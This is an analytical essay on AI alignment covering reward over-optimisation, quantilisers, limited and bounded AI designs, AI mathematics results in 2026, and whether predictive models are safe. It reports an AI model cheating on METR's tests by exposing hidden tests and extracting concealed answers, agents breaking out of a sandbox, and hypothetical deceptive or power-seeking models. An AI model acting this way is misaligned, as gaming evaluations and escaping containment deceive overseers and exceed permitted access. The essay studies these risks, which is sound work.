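Here *α* describes how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and *β* how quickly the proxy fails. In the best-of-*n* formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, and the gain is gone by twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at *d* = *e*<sup>*α*/*β* − 1</sup>, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. Stopping near the peak therefore matters a great deal, but a developer who can see only the proxy score can't tell where the peak is.

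Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-*n* curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted what happened with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. A larger chatbot didn't over-optimise noticeably more than a smaller one, although the experiment compared only two sizes. Strengthening the drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score for a given amount of drift.

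One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Out of a hundred, its top answer was a swirling tornado full of sharp debris, which the gold model scored much lower. Out of 30,000, its top answer was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. The smooth curves are averages over many questions, and the gold score for a single question can fall and rise like this.

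The researchers attributed most of the eventual decline to extremal Goodhart, meaning that optimisation had pushed the answers outside the range on which the proxy was trained. Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain the decline, because under the usual assumptions it only slows the rise in true value. This fits reasonably well with the later theorems. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, so true value should have kept rising if the errors were independent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in the 2022 experiment were not independent, and that text that a reward model overrates also tends to have features that people dislike.

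The experiment is limited because its gold model isn't a person. It captures the gap between a proxy and its labels, but people's labels can also differ from what they want. In an earlier experiment with human feedback, a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) followed up with much larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, and their results suggest that the approach isn't limited to GPT-3. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their new scaling law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. They note that performance can either level off or get worse beyond a certain amount of optimisation.

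### Cheating on the test

The 2022 experiment left out adversarial Goodhart because its chatbots weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy, but current systems are. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The model cheated in some tasks, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it used code hidden in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted concealed source code that showed the expected answer.

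The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | METR gave none |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, by the strictest count. By the most generous count, it could do work that takes a person nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. One problem is that only five of the test's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

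METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. This shows that a capable system will sometimes exploit the way it is scored instead of doing the task. METR tested a finished model and didn't vary the optimisation pressure, so the result doesn't show that more training always produces more cheating. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. It did the work under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

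METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, since worse tendencies would probably have shown up too. It would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Goodhart's law also applies to measures of cheating. The rate of detected cheating is a useful measure of how much a model cheats only while developers aren't training the model to lower that rate.

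### Searching less hard

If searching hard breaks the proxy, one remedy is to search less hard. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a precise way to do this in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarised. Her method, called a *quantiliser*, restricts the search without changing the task. It starts from a base distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a person might come up with, weighted by how likely the person is to choose each one. It ranks the plans by the proxy and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

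The attraction is a guarantee that holds however bad the proxy is. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of plan *a* in the base distribution, and let *c*(*a*) be its hidden cost, meaning harm that the proxy fails to count. A quantiliser drops every plan outside the top fraction *q* and scales up the probabilities of the rest by 1/*q* so that they again add up to 1. No plan can therefore end up more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If *P*(*a*) is the quantiliser's probability of choosing plan *a*, then

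expected cost = Σ *P*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ [*p*(*a*)/*q*]*c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × the base distribution's expected cost.

Picking from the top 10% of plans can multiply the expected harm by at most 10, and picking from the top 1% by at most 100. Taylor also proved that no other method gets a better proxy score under the same limit on harm. A method that made any plan more than 1/*q* times as likely would break the limit if all the hidden harm lay in that plan. The best a method can do is therefore to make the top-scoring plans 1/*q* times as likely and never pick the others.

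Suppose that one ordinary plan in a million is catastrophic. The figures below give the guarantee in that case and roughly how many plans a simple quantiliser would have to generate to find one in the chosen fraction.

| Fraction *q* | Plans to generate | Highest possible risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
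| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | no guarantee |

In the worst case for the second row, every catastrophic plan scores well enough to be in the top thousandth. Even then, only one in 1,000 plans in that group is catastrophic, because the group contains a thousand times as many plans as there are catastrophic ones. In the last row the formula gives 10, which sets no limit on the risk because a probability can't exceed 1. The best ten-millionth of plans is smaller than the catastrophic group, so every plan in it could be catastrophic. The actual risk might be much lower if catastrophic plans score badly, but the designers would need some other reason to believe that they do.

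### What the guarantee needs

A quantiliser can help with a pivotal act only if plans good enough for the act are much more common in the base distribution than catastrophic ones. Let *g* be the share of plans that are good enough and *b* the share that are catastrophic. To have a good chance of choosing a plan that works, the quantiliser needs a *q* of about *g* or less, and at *q* = *g* the guarantee limits the risk of catastrophe to *b*/*g*. If one plan in a million is catastrophic and one in 10,000 works, the limit is 1%. If only one in a billion works, the limit exceeds 100% and the guarantee is worthless.

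This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's premise that humans can't carry out a pivotal act unaided. If he is right, hardly any of the plans that ordinary people would think of would work, and *g* is close to zero. Someone who thinks a pivotal act needs mostly political skill and ordinary engineering could believe that *g* is much larger. The designers could also raise *g* by starting from the plans of exceptionally able people, or of people with powerful tools, but such people's mistakes might be more dangerous, which would raise *b* too.

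Designers might instead split the act into many small decisions, each of which needs only a mildly unusual choice, but the increases in probability multiply across decisions. Ten separate choices, each from the best tenth of the options, can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the harm comes from the combination and not from any single step, the guarantee no longer holds. Taylor gave an extreme example of a trading system that buys or sells one share every minute. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. The trades could together encode a dangerous AI even though each one is ordinary. Quantilising over the whole sequence at once avoids this, but the designers then need a base distribution of complete plans, and must again ask how many of those plans would work.

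Quantilisers also need a source for their base distribution, since nobody can write down the probability of every plan a sensible person might make. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a system to predict human text, which may be a safer objective than changing the world, and asking it how a good person would carry out the task. But one unusual answer might come from a person who only thinks they are good, and another might be what a deceptive AI would write while posing as a brilliant biologist. Quantilising with a small *q* selects for such very unlikely samples. The post concludes that quantilising makes such a system more dangerous by about as much as it makes it more powerful. A commenter replied that the point is to be safer than systems that don't start from human behaviour, in cases where the base distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. That seems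 a fair defence of quantilisers for ordinary work, but hardly for a pivotal act.

Another objection is that searching takes a lot of computation. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples takes roughly 1,000 times as much work as producing one, and *Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that this could compete with training a larger model for longer.

A subtler assumption is that hidden effects are only ever harmful. Suppose half of all ordinary plans have hidden benefits worth 100 and the other half have hidden harms worth 100. These average out to zero, so the base distribution looks harmless. But if the harmful half scores better on the proxy, a quantiliser with *q* = ½ picks a harmful plan every time. The proof still holds if one counts only the harms, but it doesn't account for losing the benefits that used to balance them. MIRI lists among the weaknesses Taylor acknowledged that quantilisers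 do badly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Actions that affect the long-run future may well be like this.

Critics also object that a quantiliser might satisfy its proxy by building a maximiser. Taylor replies that people rarely do this in ordinary work, so it is unlikely under the base distribution and stays unlikely if *q* is moderate. This reply weakens as *q* shrinks. It also depends on what counts as ordinary work, since building a powerful AI may be a fairly ordinary idea for someone whose job is to stop every dangerous AI project in the world.

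Removing the highest-scoring plans would help if the designers knew that the dangerous plans were concentrated there. But that requires knowing where the proxy fails, and if they knew much about that, they could fix the proxy. LessWrong's wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantiliser as more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

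## Can an AI be limited enough to be safe and still useful enough?

Quantilisers restrict how hard a system searches. Designers can also restrict what a system can do, which subjects it understands or what it may output. Each restriction can make the system safer, but with enough of them it becomes useless. Arbital's *Relevant limited AI* describes the open problem of finding an AI that is limited enough to be much safer but can still do something useful enough to prevent catastrophe.

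The page suggests three kinds of task to look for. One has a goal so easy to specify that the designers can hardly get it wrong. Another needs only a known algorithm that never modifies itself. The third leaves the AI so few options that none of them is dangerous, yet one solves a problem people couldn't have solved alone.

### The theorem-proving oracle

Arbital's example of the third kind is an AI that only proves theorems. People give it a statement in a formal language, and it writes a proof that a computer can check. The proof goes to a simple verifier in a sealed-off program, whose exact code the AI doesn't know. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, then deletes the proof. The AI runs inside a shielded box.

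Nobody reads anything the AI writes, so it has very little chance to persuade or trick anyone. A thousand questions produce at most 1,000 ones and zeros, about as much information as a line and a half of plain text. If the verifier has no exploitable bugs, a 1 guarantees that the statement is provable, and the AI can mislead people only by holding back a proof it has found. A 0 therefore doesn't show that a statement is false. Arbital suggests that such a system might be "cognitively containable", meaning that its designers know about every kind of option it has.

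It is hard to know what to ask an AI that only proves theorems. According to Arbital, nobody had proposed a plan that would save the world if people knew which theorems follow from the standard axioms of set theory. Humanity also can't solve the problem by agreeing to build only theorem provers, because it lacks the coordination to stick to one kind of AI indefinitely.

One-bit answers can be more useful than they look, though. Somebody who wants the 256-bit key that turns a known message into a known piece of scrambled text can ask whether such a key begins with 1, then ask about the next digit, and so on. They would have the whole key after a few hundred questions, if the cipher has a weakness the AI can find. The same method would recover the design of a machine if somebody could state in set theory exactly what the machine must do. For a machine that melts GPUs and harms nothing else,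 that statement would have to include a good deal of physics and much of what people care about. And if many designs fitted the statement, the AI could steer people towards one of them by withholding proofs about the others, which would make the box less secure.

### What other limits cost

A task-based AGI, which carries out finite jobs for its users, gives up much less. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, included such a "pivotal tool" in a 2019 list of AI safety "success stories". In the discussion of the list, one participant imagined ordering it to provide the ability to shut down unsafe AI projects for the foreseeable future, with as little disruption as possible, and to interpret these instructions as the user intended.

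The drawback is that the outcome depends on the user's judgement. The owners of a pivotal tool are tempted to misuse it every time they use it, whereas people who build a Sovereign are tempted mainly during development. Well-meaning owners could also go wrong. Dai worried that AI could give people power faster than their morals could adapt, or supply them with wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments. The participant who proposed the order imagined highly competent, careful owners whose act would prevent such problems. Another replied that good owners make failure less likely but don't make the plan any less dependent on its owners.

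A *low-impact* AI is penalised for changing the world. In a simple version, it maximises *T* − *λI*, where *T* is the value of the task, *I* measures how much the world differs from one in which the AI did nothing, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. This makes sense for a small task like fetching coffee. But a pivotal act has a huge impact by definition, so a penalty strong enough to rule out disasters may rule out the act too.

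To illustrate the difficulty with invented numbers, suppose the act is worth 100 points and changes the world by 1,000 units, so the AI attempts it only if *λ* is below 0.1. At *λ* = 0.05, success is worth a net 50 points and a side effect of 50 units incurs a penalty of 2.5. The AI will therefore cause that side effect if doing so raises its chance of success by more than five percentage points. At *λ* = 0.099, it would never cause the side effect, but it would refuse to carry out the act if its estimate of the act's impact rose by just over 1%. Designers could exempt the intended effects from the penalty, but they would then have to decide whether the failure of hospital computers when the GPUs melt is an intended effect, which again requires specifying what people value.

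Hubinger (2020) considers two other limits in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*: whether a leading developer could afford the training each proposal requires, and whether the resulting system could do what people want from advanced AI. He also assesses whether each proposal's objective is a good one and whether the trained system would pursue it.

*STEM AI* limits the subjects a system learns about. Developers train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it isn't modelling anything else. A system with no detailed model of people is much less able to trick them. It could still design proteins or nanotechnology, which Hubinger thinks might give its owners a decisive advantage. But it can't help to align other AIs, because its safety depends on not modelling humans at all. He says it is the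 only proposal on his list with this limitation. It might therefore leave the world with technology that makes dangerous AI easier to build and no better idea of how to align it. He suggests using it to develop something like brain emulation, which would return to the idea of the fifty uploaded researchers, but he is unsure how much that would help. A system limited to engineering could also design another AI that has no such limit.

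With *microscope AI*, people train a system to predict some body of data, check that it isn't optimising, and then study its internals to learn what it has discovered. They make the decisions themselves and never ask the system to do anything. This could suit an act that depends on a few very important choices, since people can give each one enough attention, but it wouldn't suit running a fleet of machines. It also assumes that somebody can tell modelling from optimising, and Hubinger doubts that there is a clean line between them. A model that can answer "what is the best move for this player?" must in some sense be searching for good moves.

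Drexler (2019) proposed a less centralised approach in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that AI need not be one general agent, because many separate services could together do everything such an agent could, including developing new services. Translation is one of his examples of a service that could be superintelligent and still safe. Agents would be one product among many, and progress would not depend on them. The drawback is a lack of control over what others do. This approach has no built-in way to stop somebody from assembling an agent, which Drexler lists among the risks.

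Some of these limits would make an AI only slightly less useful for ordinary purposes. In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) argued that most of the promised benefits of advanced AI, such as new drugs and fusion power, are available from systems with little agency or long-range planning. They expected such a restriction to reduce usefulness most in long-term strategy, national security, military operations in hostile environments and autonomous scientific discovery. Unfortunately, these are roughly the areas in which an AI would need to be capable to carry out a forcible pivotal act.

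### Red cars and blue cars

Limiting the subjects an AI works on is a solution only if the AI can have the useful abilities without the dangerous ones. Ngo and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2021 debate on this question. Ngo expected that an AI could become far better than humans at proving theorems without having any goals about the outside world, and that systems trained mainly to predict would lack many of the mechanisms people use to pursue goals.

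Yudkowsky answered that it's very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but isn't close to driving blue ones well. A designer might train it to refuse blue cars, but never showing it a blue car won't make it bad at driving them, because the two tasks have almost everything in common. He thought science and taking control of the world also have a lot in common, though this is harder to see. People prove theorems with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with other people. Anyone who doesn't know what the tasks share will therefore overestimate how easily they can be separated.

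Ngo replied that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, because people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed that somebody who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume anything that can see can also hear.

Ngo argued that human brains are a poor guide to what AIs will be like. Evolution selected people for surviving and gaining status in a tribe, and hardly at all for science. It could also pass on only what fits in a small genome, so each person has to relearn what their parents knew, which favours general learners who actively pursue goals. Engineers who train an AI on science problems apply nearly the opposite pressures. Such an AI might be brilliant for a few hours but lose track of a week-long project, because nobody had trained it to remember that long. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIs can exceed limits of this kind.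 He recalled a language model that developers had trained to attend to about 380 tokens (pieces of text) at once, but that turned out to work with about 4,000.

In a later exchange, Ngo accepted that a sufficiently general AI could take over the world whatever its designers had trained it for, but he asked whether the *first* AI able to do a pivotal task would also be able to take over. Humans took over the planet long before any of them could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, because human intelligence is better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. An AI might develop these abilities in the reverse order. Somebody objected that humans might have proved the hypothesis earlier if they had cared about it as much as they cared about power, which is hard to test.

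Yudkowsky and Ngo were closer on mathematics than this suggests. Yudkowsky thought a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't an agent was quite plausible. He thought analysing data the AI hadn't helped collect, such as particle collider records, was more dangerous than mathematics but perhaps less dangerous than active science. Active science requires forming hypotheses about the real world and planning experiments, which means searching for actions that have particular effects. But he knew of no pivotal act that used only the safer tasks. Ngo admitted that he hadn't been very specific about his own candidate, alignment research.

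### Mathematics as a test

AI has since become very good at mathematics. In July 2025, OpenAI ran its own test of an experimental model on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and the model scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more problems. It said nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least ten years. Willison (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that each solution cost less than $2,000 in computing, and notes that the company didn't say how many failed attempts it had also paid for.

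On 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger set of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had expanded these tests because its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. It gave the model about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for each family of results.

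How much of this is correct isn't settled. The best evidence is a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but more than half of the main results had no Lean proof at release. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The table combines figures from Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) with an account of OpenAI's other claims in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

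| OpenAI's claim | Date in 2026 | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow | 8 September | The Lean code doesn't match the paper, but probably does contain a solution |
| 722 manuscripts on many subjects | 6 October | OpenAI withdrew three and revised 14; about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs |
| A proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions | 26 October | OpenAI has released the proof for experts to study |
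| A disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how fast algorithms can be | 26 October | OpenAI has released this too |
| A proof that Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound | 26 October | OpenAI is withholding all 1,147 pages while five physicists decide what to do with them |

The Navier–Stokes case shows a weakness in the theorem-proving oracle. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found the mismatch between the code and the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A verifier can guarantee that a formal statement is provable, but not that the statement or the proof is the one people have in mind. Mathematicians also want to understand proofs. Many complain that they can't follow the AI's, and the oracle wouldn't give them a proof at all.

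Even if most of the claims hold up, they fit Arbital's view that theorems alone don't avert catastrophe. OpenAI hasn't even pulled ahead of its rivals, since *AI is changing math* (Axios, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported advances. Code-breaking comes closest to an exception, because a system that could break most encryption would be a serious weapon. Willison mentions that Anthropic had spent $100,000 using Claude to find cryptographic weaknesses. Still, the strongest results are only a few months old, and their consequences may take longer to appear.

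The same facts do little to settle the dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Ngo expected superhuman mathematics before any takeover, and Yudkowsky also thought that possible. The kind of system that succeeded is more relevant to their disagreement. The fairly safe prover that Yudkowsky had in mind in 2021 was a shallow specialist trained by playing against itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* (2025) describes the Olympiad model as a general-purpose reasoning system that worked in plain language. DeepMind's AlphaProof, by contrast, is a more specialised prover that combines a neural network with formal symbolic tools. An OpenAI researcher said that the same reinforcement learning system had helped train ChatGPT Agent and a model that wrote code for nearly ten hours in a programming contest.

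More recent results follow this pattern. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI says has solved open problems, is a general product. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that Meta has said its Muse Spark model helped mathematicians solve five open problems through an ordinary chat window. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing *Scientific American*, reports that almost all the October results came from one agent answering one prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes work took a large swarm of agents.

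This is some evidence for the red-car argument. Training that made models good at mathematics also helped to make them good at acting on computers. ETV Bharat also reports that in July, OpenAI agents under test broke out of their sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents may not have been the model that wrote the proofs. But if one developer's general systems can both write proofs and break into computers, the developer can't argue that they are safe because they only do mathematics.

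Ngo can fairly answer that these systems are far better at mathematics than at taking over the world, which is the order he predicted. The result also doesn't show that a narrow prover is impossible. AlphaProof came fairly close to one, but companies have commercial reasons to prefer a single model that does everything. Relying on a narrow prover is therefore partly a coordination problem, as Arbital said of the oracle, because somebody would have to persuade developers to give up the more profitable design.

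### Bounded AI

Mateusz's *Bounded AI might be viable*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, makes a case for the narrow route. A bounded AI could have large effects, but only within a chosen field and under known constraints, and people could interrupt it before those effects became unacceptable.

The proposal treats capability as a space with many dimensions instead of a single quantity. Some combinations of abilities are dangerous, and some are enough to deliver much of what people want from superintelligence. There may be a "Goldilocks zone" of systems that are strong where it's useful and weak where strength would be dangerous. Mateusz conjectures that people can safely get the main benefits of superintelligence from these systems, and gives AlphaFold as an existing example.

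One of his designs is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs. It has to read the literature, browse the web, plan experiments and correct faults while the experiments run. It mustn't be good at modelling human psychology, or at the computer engineering it would need to copy itself elsewhere. A person or a non-AI program checks each experiment for safety before it goes ahead.

It is doubtful whether anyone can train such a system. Mateusz drew hope from the uneven abilities of models at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, which could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly, even after somebody explained how. He acknowledged that this unevenness might disappear, and that designers would then have to create it deliberately, for example by leaving politics and society out of the training data for a drug-research model. AI's mathematical results in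 2026 suggest that they will have to do this. An assistant that browses and plans experiments is already less narrow than AlphaFold, and the best models for those tasks are general ones.

The conjecture also sets a different standard of usefulness from that of a pivotal act, because curing diseases would be enough to meet it. Mateusz hopes bounded systems could help indirectly, by being profitable enough that developers lose interest in racing to AGI. This could work without any single decisive act, but only if nearly all developers lost interest.

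He explicitly rules out using bounded systems to automate AI alignment research. Designers have to understand a field well to limit an AI's effects in it, and he thinks nobody yet understands alignment well enough to do this safely. Bounded systems could take on parts of the work whose results people can reliably check. For instance, an AI might look for errors in a formal proof, but it shouldn't decide whether a new training method produces honest systems. Ngo's candidate for a pivotal act therefore falls mostly outside the zone. STEM AI can't carry it out either, because doing so would require it to think about humans.

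## Why might prediction be a safer goal than changing the world?

Keeping an AI ignorant of people makes it less useful, and companies have little reason to keep their systems narrow. Another approach is to let the AI learn about everything but restrict its objective. An AI trained to predict can model politics, chemistry and human psychology in detail, but its training rewards only accurate probabilities. The argument that this is safer starts with how training scores a forecast.

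### Scoring a forecast

Suppose a forecaster reports a probability *q* of rain tomorrow. Under the *logarithmic score*, they receive ln *q* if it rains and ln(1 − *q*) if it stays dry. If the true probability of rain is *p*, their average score is

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*).

The table compares this with a simpler rule, in which the forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The true probability of rain is 0.7.

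| Reported probability | Average logarithmic score | Average under the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 1 | minus infinity | 0.70 |

Under the simpler rule, a forecaster does best by exaggerating to certainty. The logarithmic score removes this incentive by penalising confident mistakes severely. Its average changes with *q* at the rate *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = *p*, so an honest report does best whatever the true probability is. Statisticians call such a rule a *proper scoring rule*. The 0.154 that the forecaster loses by reporting 0.9 is the KL divergence between the true and reported probabilities, the same quantity that developers use to measure how far a chatbot drifts during RLHF.

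Language models learn from this score. In *pre-training*, a model reads existing text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, and training adjusts its parameters to raise the average score. The result is a *base model*, which developers usually train further before releasing it.

### No stake in the outcome

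An AI that aims to protect a dam has a reason to send engineers, and one that aims to flood the valley has a reason to sabotage the dam. A predictor that is given a logarithmic score for estimating whether the dam will fail has no reason to do either. As long as its forecast doesn't affect the dam, it can choose only the probability *q* that it reports, and it expects to score best by reporting the probability it believes, whether or not the dam's failure would be a disaster.

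The condition about effects matters because a system that could make the world more predictable would score better by doing so. An honest forecaster's average score is −0.611 when the true probability is 0.7, but −0.056 when it is 0.99. A system can't influence the text it predicts during pre-training, because that text already exists. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) also assumes that the predictor is *myopic*, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as it can and never gives a worse one to make later predictions easier. Even then, one model's output can affect what the next model learns. In an example from *why simulator ais want to be active inference ais*, people copy a model's explanation of a formula into papers and blogs, and the next model learns from those.

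A forum *FAQ* on "goal agnosticism" makes the fullest case that a predictor has no unconditional preferences about the world. It imagines a machine with a switch. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it runs "DevilBot", which seeks the worst possible outcomes. The machine as a whole has no fixed goal, but it is clearly unsafe, so the *FAQ* also requires that a random sample of the system's behaviour be very unlikely to be dangerous. It argues that a language model meets this requirement because it resembles a switch with 10<sup>500</sup> positions, only one of which runs DevilBot.

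That number is only an illustration, and it is only slightly reassuring because nobody would set the switch at random. Someone planning a pivotal act would look for the rare settings that produce extraordinarily capable behaviour, and dangerous settings may be much more common among them. Quantilisers have the same problem when *q* is small. The writer accepts that a predictor will do terrible things if people ask it to predict terrible things, but thinks it matters that a person has to make that request. He or she is about 70% confident that some roughly goal-agnostic design could provide strongly superhuman abilities in a useful way.

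In 2021, Ngo argued that predictors would also lack much of the machinery for pursuing goals. He took GPT-3 as some evidence, since it could do various reasoning tasks without acting much like an agent. He said he would have been significantly less optimistic if developers had needed to train language models on tasks in complex environments first. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had mostly memorised shallow patterns. He suspected that making it bigger wouldn't be enough to produce AGI, precisely because it was so unlike an agent.

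Developers have since taken an approach somewhere between the two. They still begin with a predictor, as Ngo hoped, but OpenAI used reinforcement learning to produce its Olympiad model and its agents, so it is important to know how much of the predictor remains after such training.

### Would a perfect predictor be safe?

An objective is *outer aligned at optimum* if every model that performs perfectly on it is aligned with what people want. In his 2020 overview of safety proposals, Hubinger argued that STEM AI and microscope AI probably fail this test because they rely on prediction. An ideal predictor would consider every computer program that could have generated its data and give more weight to shorter ones, a weighting called a *universal prior*. Some programs might describe worlds whose inhabitants want to influence ours and would predict accurately until a false answer served them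 better.

*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* replies that a program that gives a false answer is not predicting perfectly. Of the many universal priors, the one that does best on all the data a model ever receives will never sacrifice accuracy to gain power. A model that answers every science question correctly can't use its answers to manipulate anyone, because changing any answer would make it wrong. The post adds that imitating a person means predicting what they will do and then doing it, so if prediction were unsafe at its optimum, imitation would be too. Yet Hubinger had judged a proposal based on imitation to be probably outer aligned.

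This reply moves the danger but doesn't remove it. A hostile program could do well on all the training and test data and give its first false answer only once people relied on it. Until then, nobody could tell it apart from a perfect predictor. The post therefore treats hostile programs as an inner alignment problem. It also makes an exception to its main claim for forecasts that affect what happens.

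It is also hard to say what perfect prediction means for a language model, because a prompt that nobody has ever written has no continuation to check a prediction against. By contrast, a program can check whether a chess move wins, and anyone predicting what a camera will show can wait and see. The post suggests imagining all the ways history could have gone since, say, the start of the internet, with quantum chance as the only source of variation. The model's predictions would then be judged against the unseen text from those histories in which somebody trained the same model on the same data. The writer admits that this is rather contrived. The difficulty is serious for pivotal acts, because a prompt meant to help with one would probably describe something that has never happened, so nobody could check the answer against a record.

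### Simulators and their characters

*Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) describes base models as simulators. Its *simulator hypothesis* is that a model trained to predict text will, with strong enough optimisation, simulate the processes that produced that text. To continue a conversation between two people, for example, a model may have to infer what each is thinking. Hubinger and colleagues add that it must also model the speakers' surroundings, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. They compare pre-training to predicting what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process that turns events into web pages and web pages into training data.

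This view separates the model from the characters it produces. Some prompts, such as a request to describe a quiet forest, produce no agent. A request for a speech in favour of recycling does produce a speaker with an aim, but the model doesn't share that aim and would write the opposing speech if prompted to. In an adventure story, it puts enemies in the hero's way because such stories usually have them. According to the *prediction orthogonality hypothesis*, which Bereska and Gavves take from the pseudonymous writer janus, a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill. A sufficiently capable character could therefore be dangerous even though the model has no goal of its own.

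The word "simulate" may be too strong for what language models do. If a web page lists scrambled passwords, each followed by the original, whoever made the list had to scramble the passwords, but a model predicting the list in order has to unscramble them. Zack M. Davis accepts that language models are predictors and probably don't work by running a simulation forward step by step. He still thinks the idea behind the word captures the most surprising development of recent years.

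### The simplicity argument

Rewarding a model for prediction doesn't guarantee that training produces a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues list nine things a language model might be internally. They discard four, including a loose collection of rules of thumb, because they don't expect those to reach human-level ability across many tasks. Any of the other five could do well in pre-training.

| What the model might be | Why it would predict well |
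|---|---|
| An agent that minimises its current prediction error | Accuracy is its goal |
| An agent that maximises accuracy over the long run | Accuracy is its goal, but it might give a bad answer now to make later ones easier |
| A deceptive agent that seeks power | Good predictions help it get through training with its real goal intact |
| A general inductor | It weighs up every process that could have generated its data, including simulated ones |
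| A predictive model with fixed, physical "cameras" | It predicts what particular physical sources, such as certain websites, will show |

Hubinger and colleagues want the last of these. They argue that training might produce it, assuming that training tends to favour solutions with short descriptions. All five need a detailed model of the world, so their descriptions differ in length mainly because of what else they have to specify, above all the goal.

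How simple a goal is to specify could strongly affect whether training produces an AI that has it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each extra bit of description halves the weight that training gives a solution, and that "satisfy human preferences" takes 60 bits to specify but "make paperclips" takes only 20. Training would then give a deceptive paperclip maximiser about a trillion times as much weight as an AI that truly had the intended goal. "Minimise prediction error" might also take about 20 bits, in which case the deceptive AI would lose this advantage. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider prediction the easiest inner alignment problem they know of among approaches that might be both safe and competitive.

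Even if prediction is as simple as any one long-term goal a deceptive agent could have, there are a great many such goals, and a thousand equally simple ones would together outweigh prediction by a thousand to one. Hubinger and colleagues give other reasons to expect less deception. A deceptive agent needs to plan for the future and understand its own situation, but pre-training doesn't directly reward the first and gives a model only a weak incentive to do the second. But a model that predicts people must already represent their long-term planning, and further training could repurpose that machinery to pursue a goal of the model's own.

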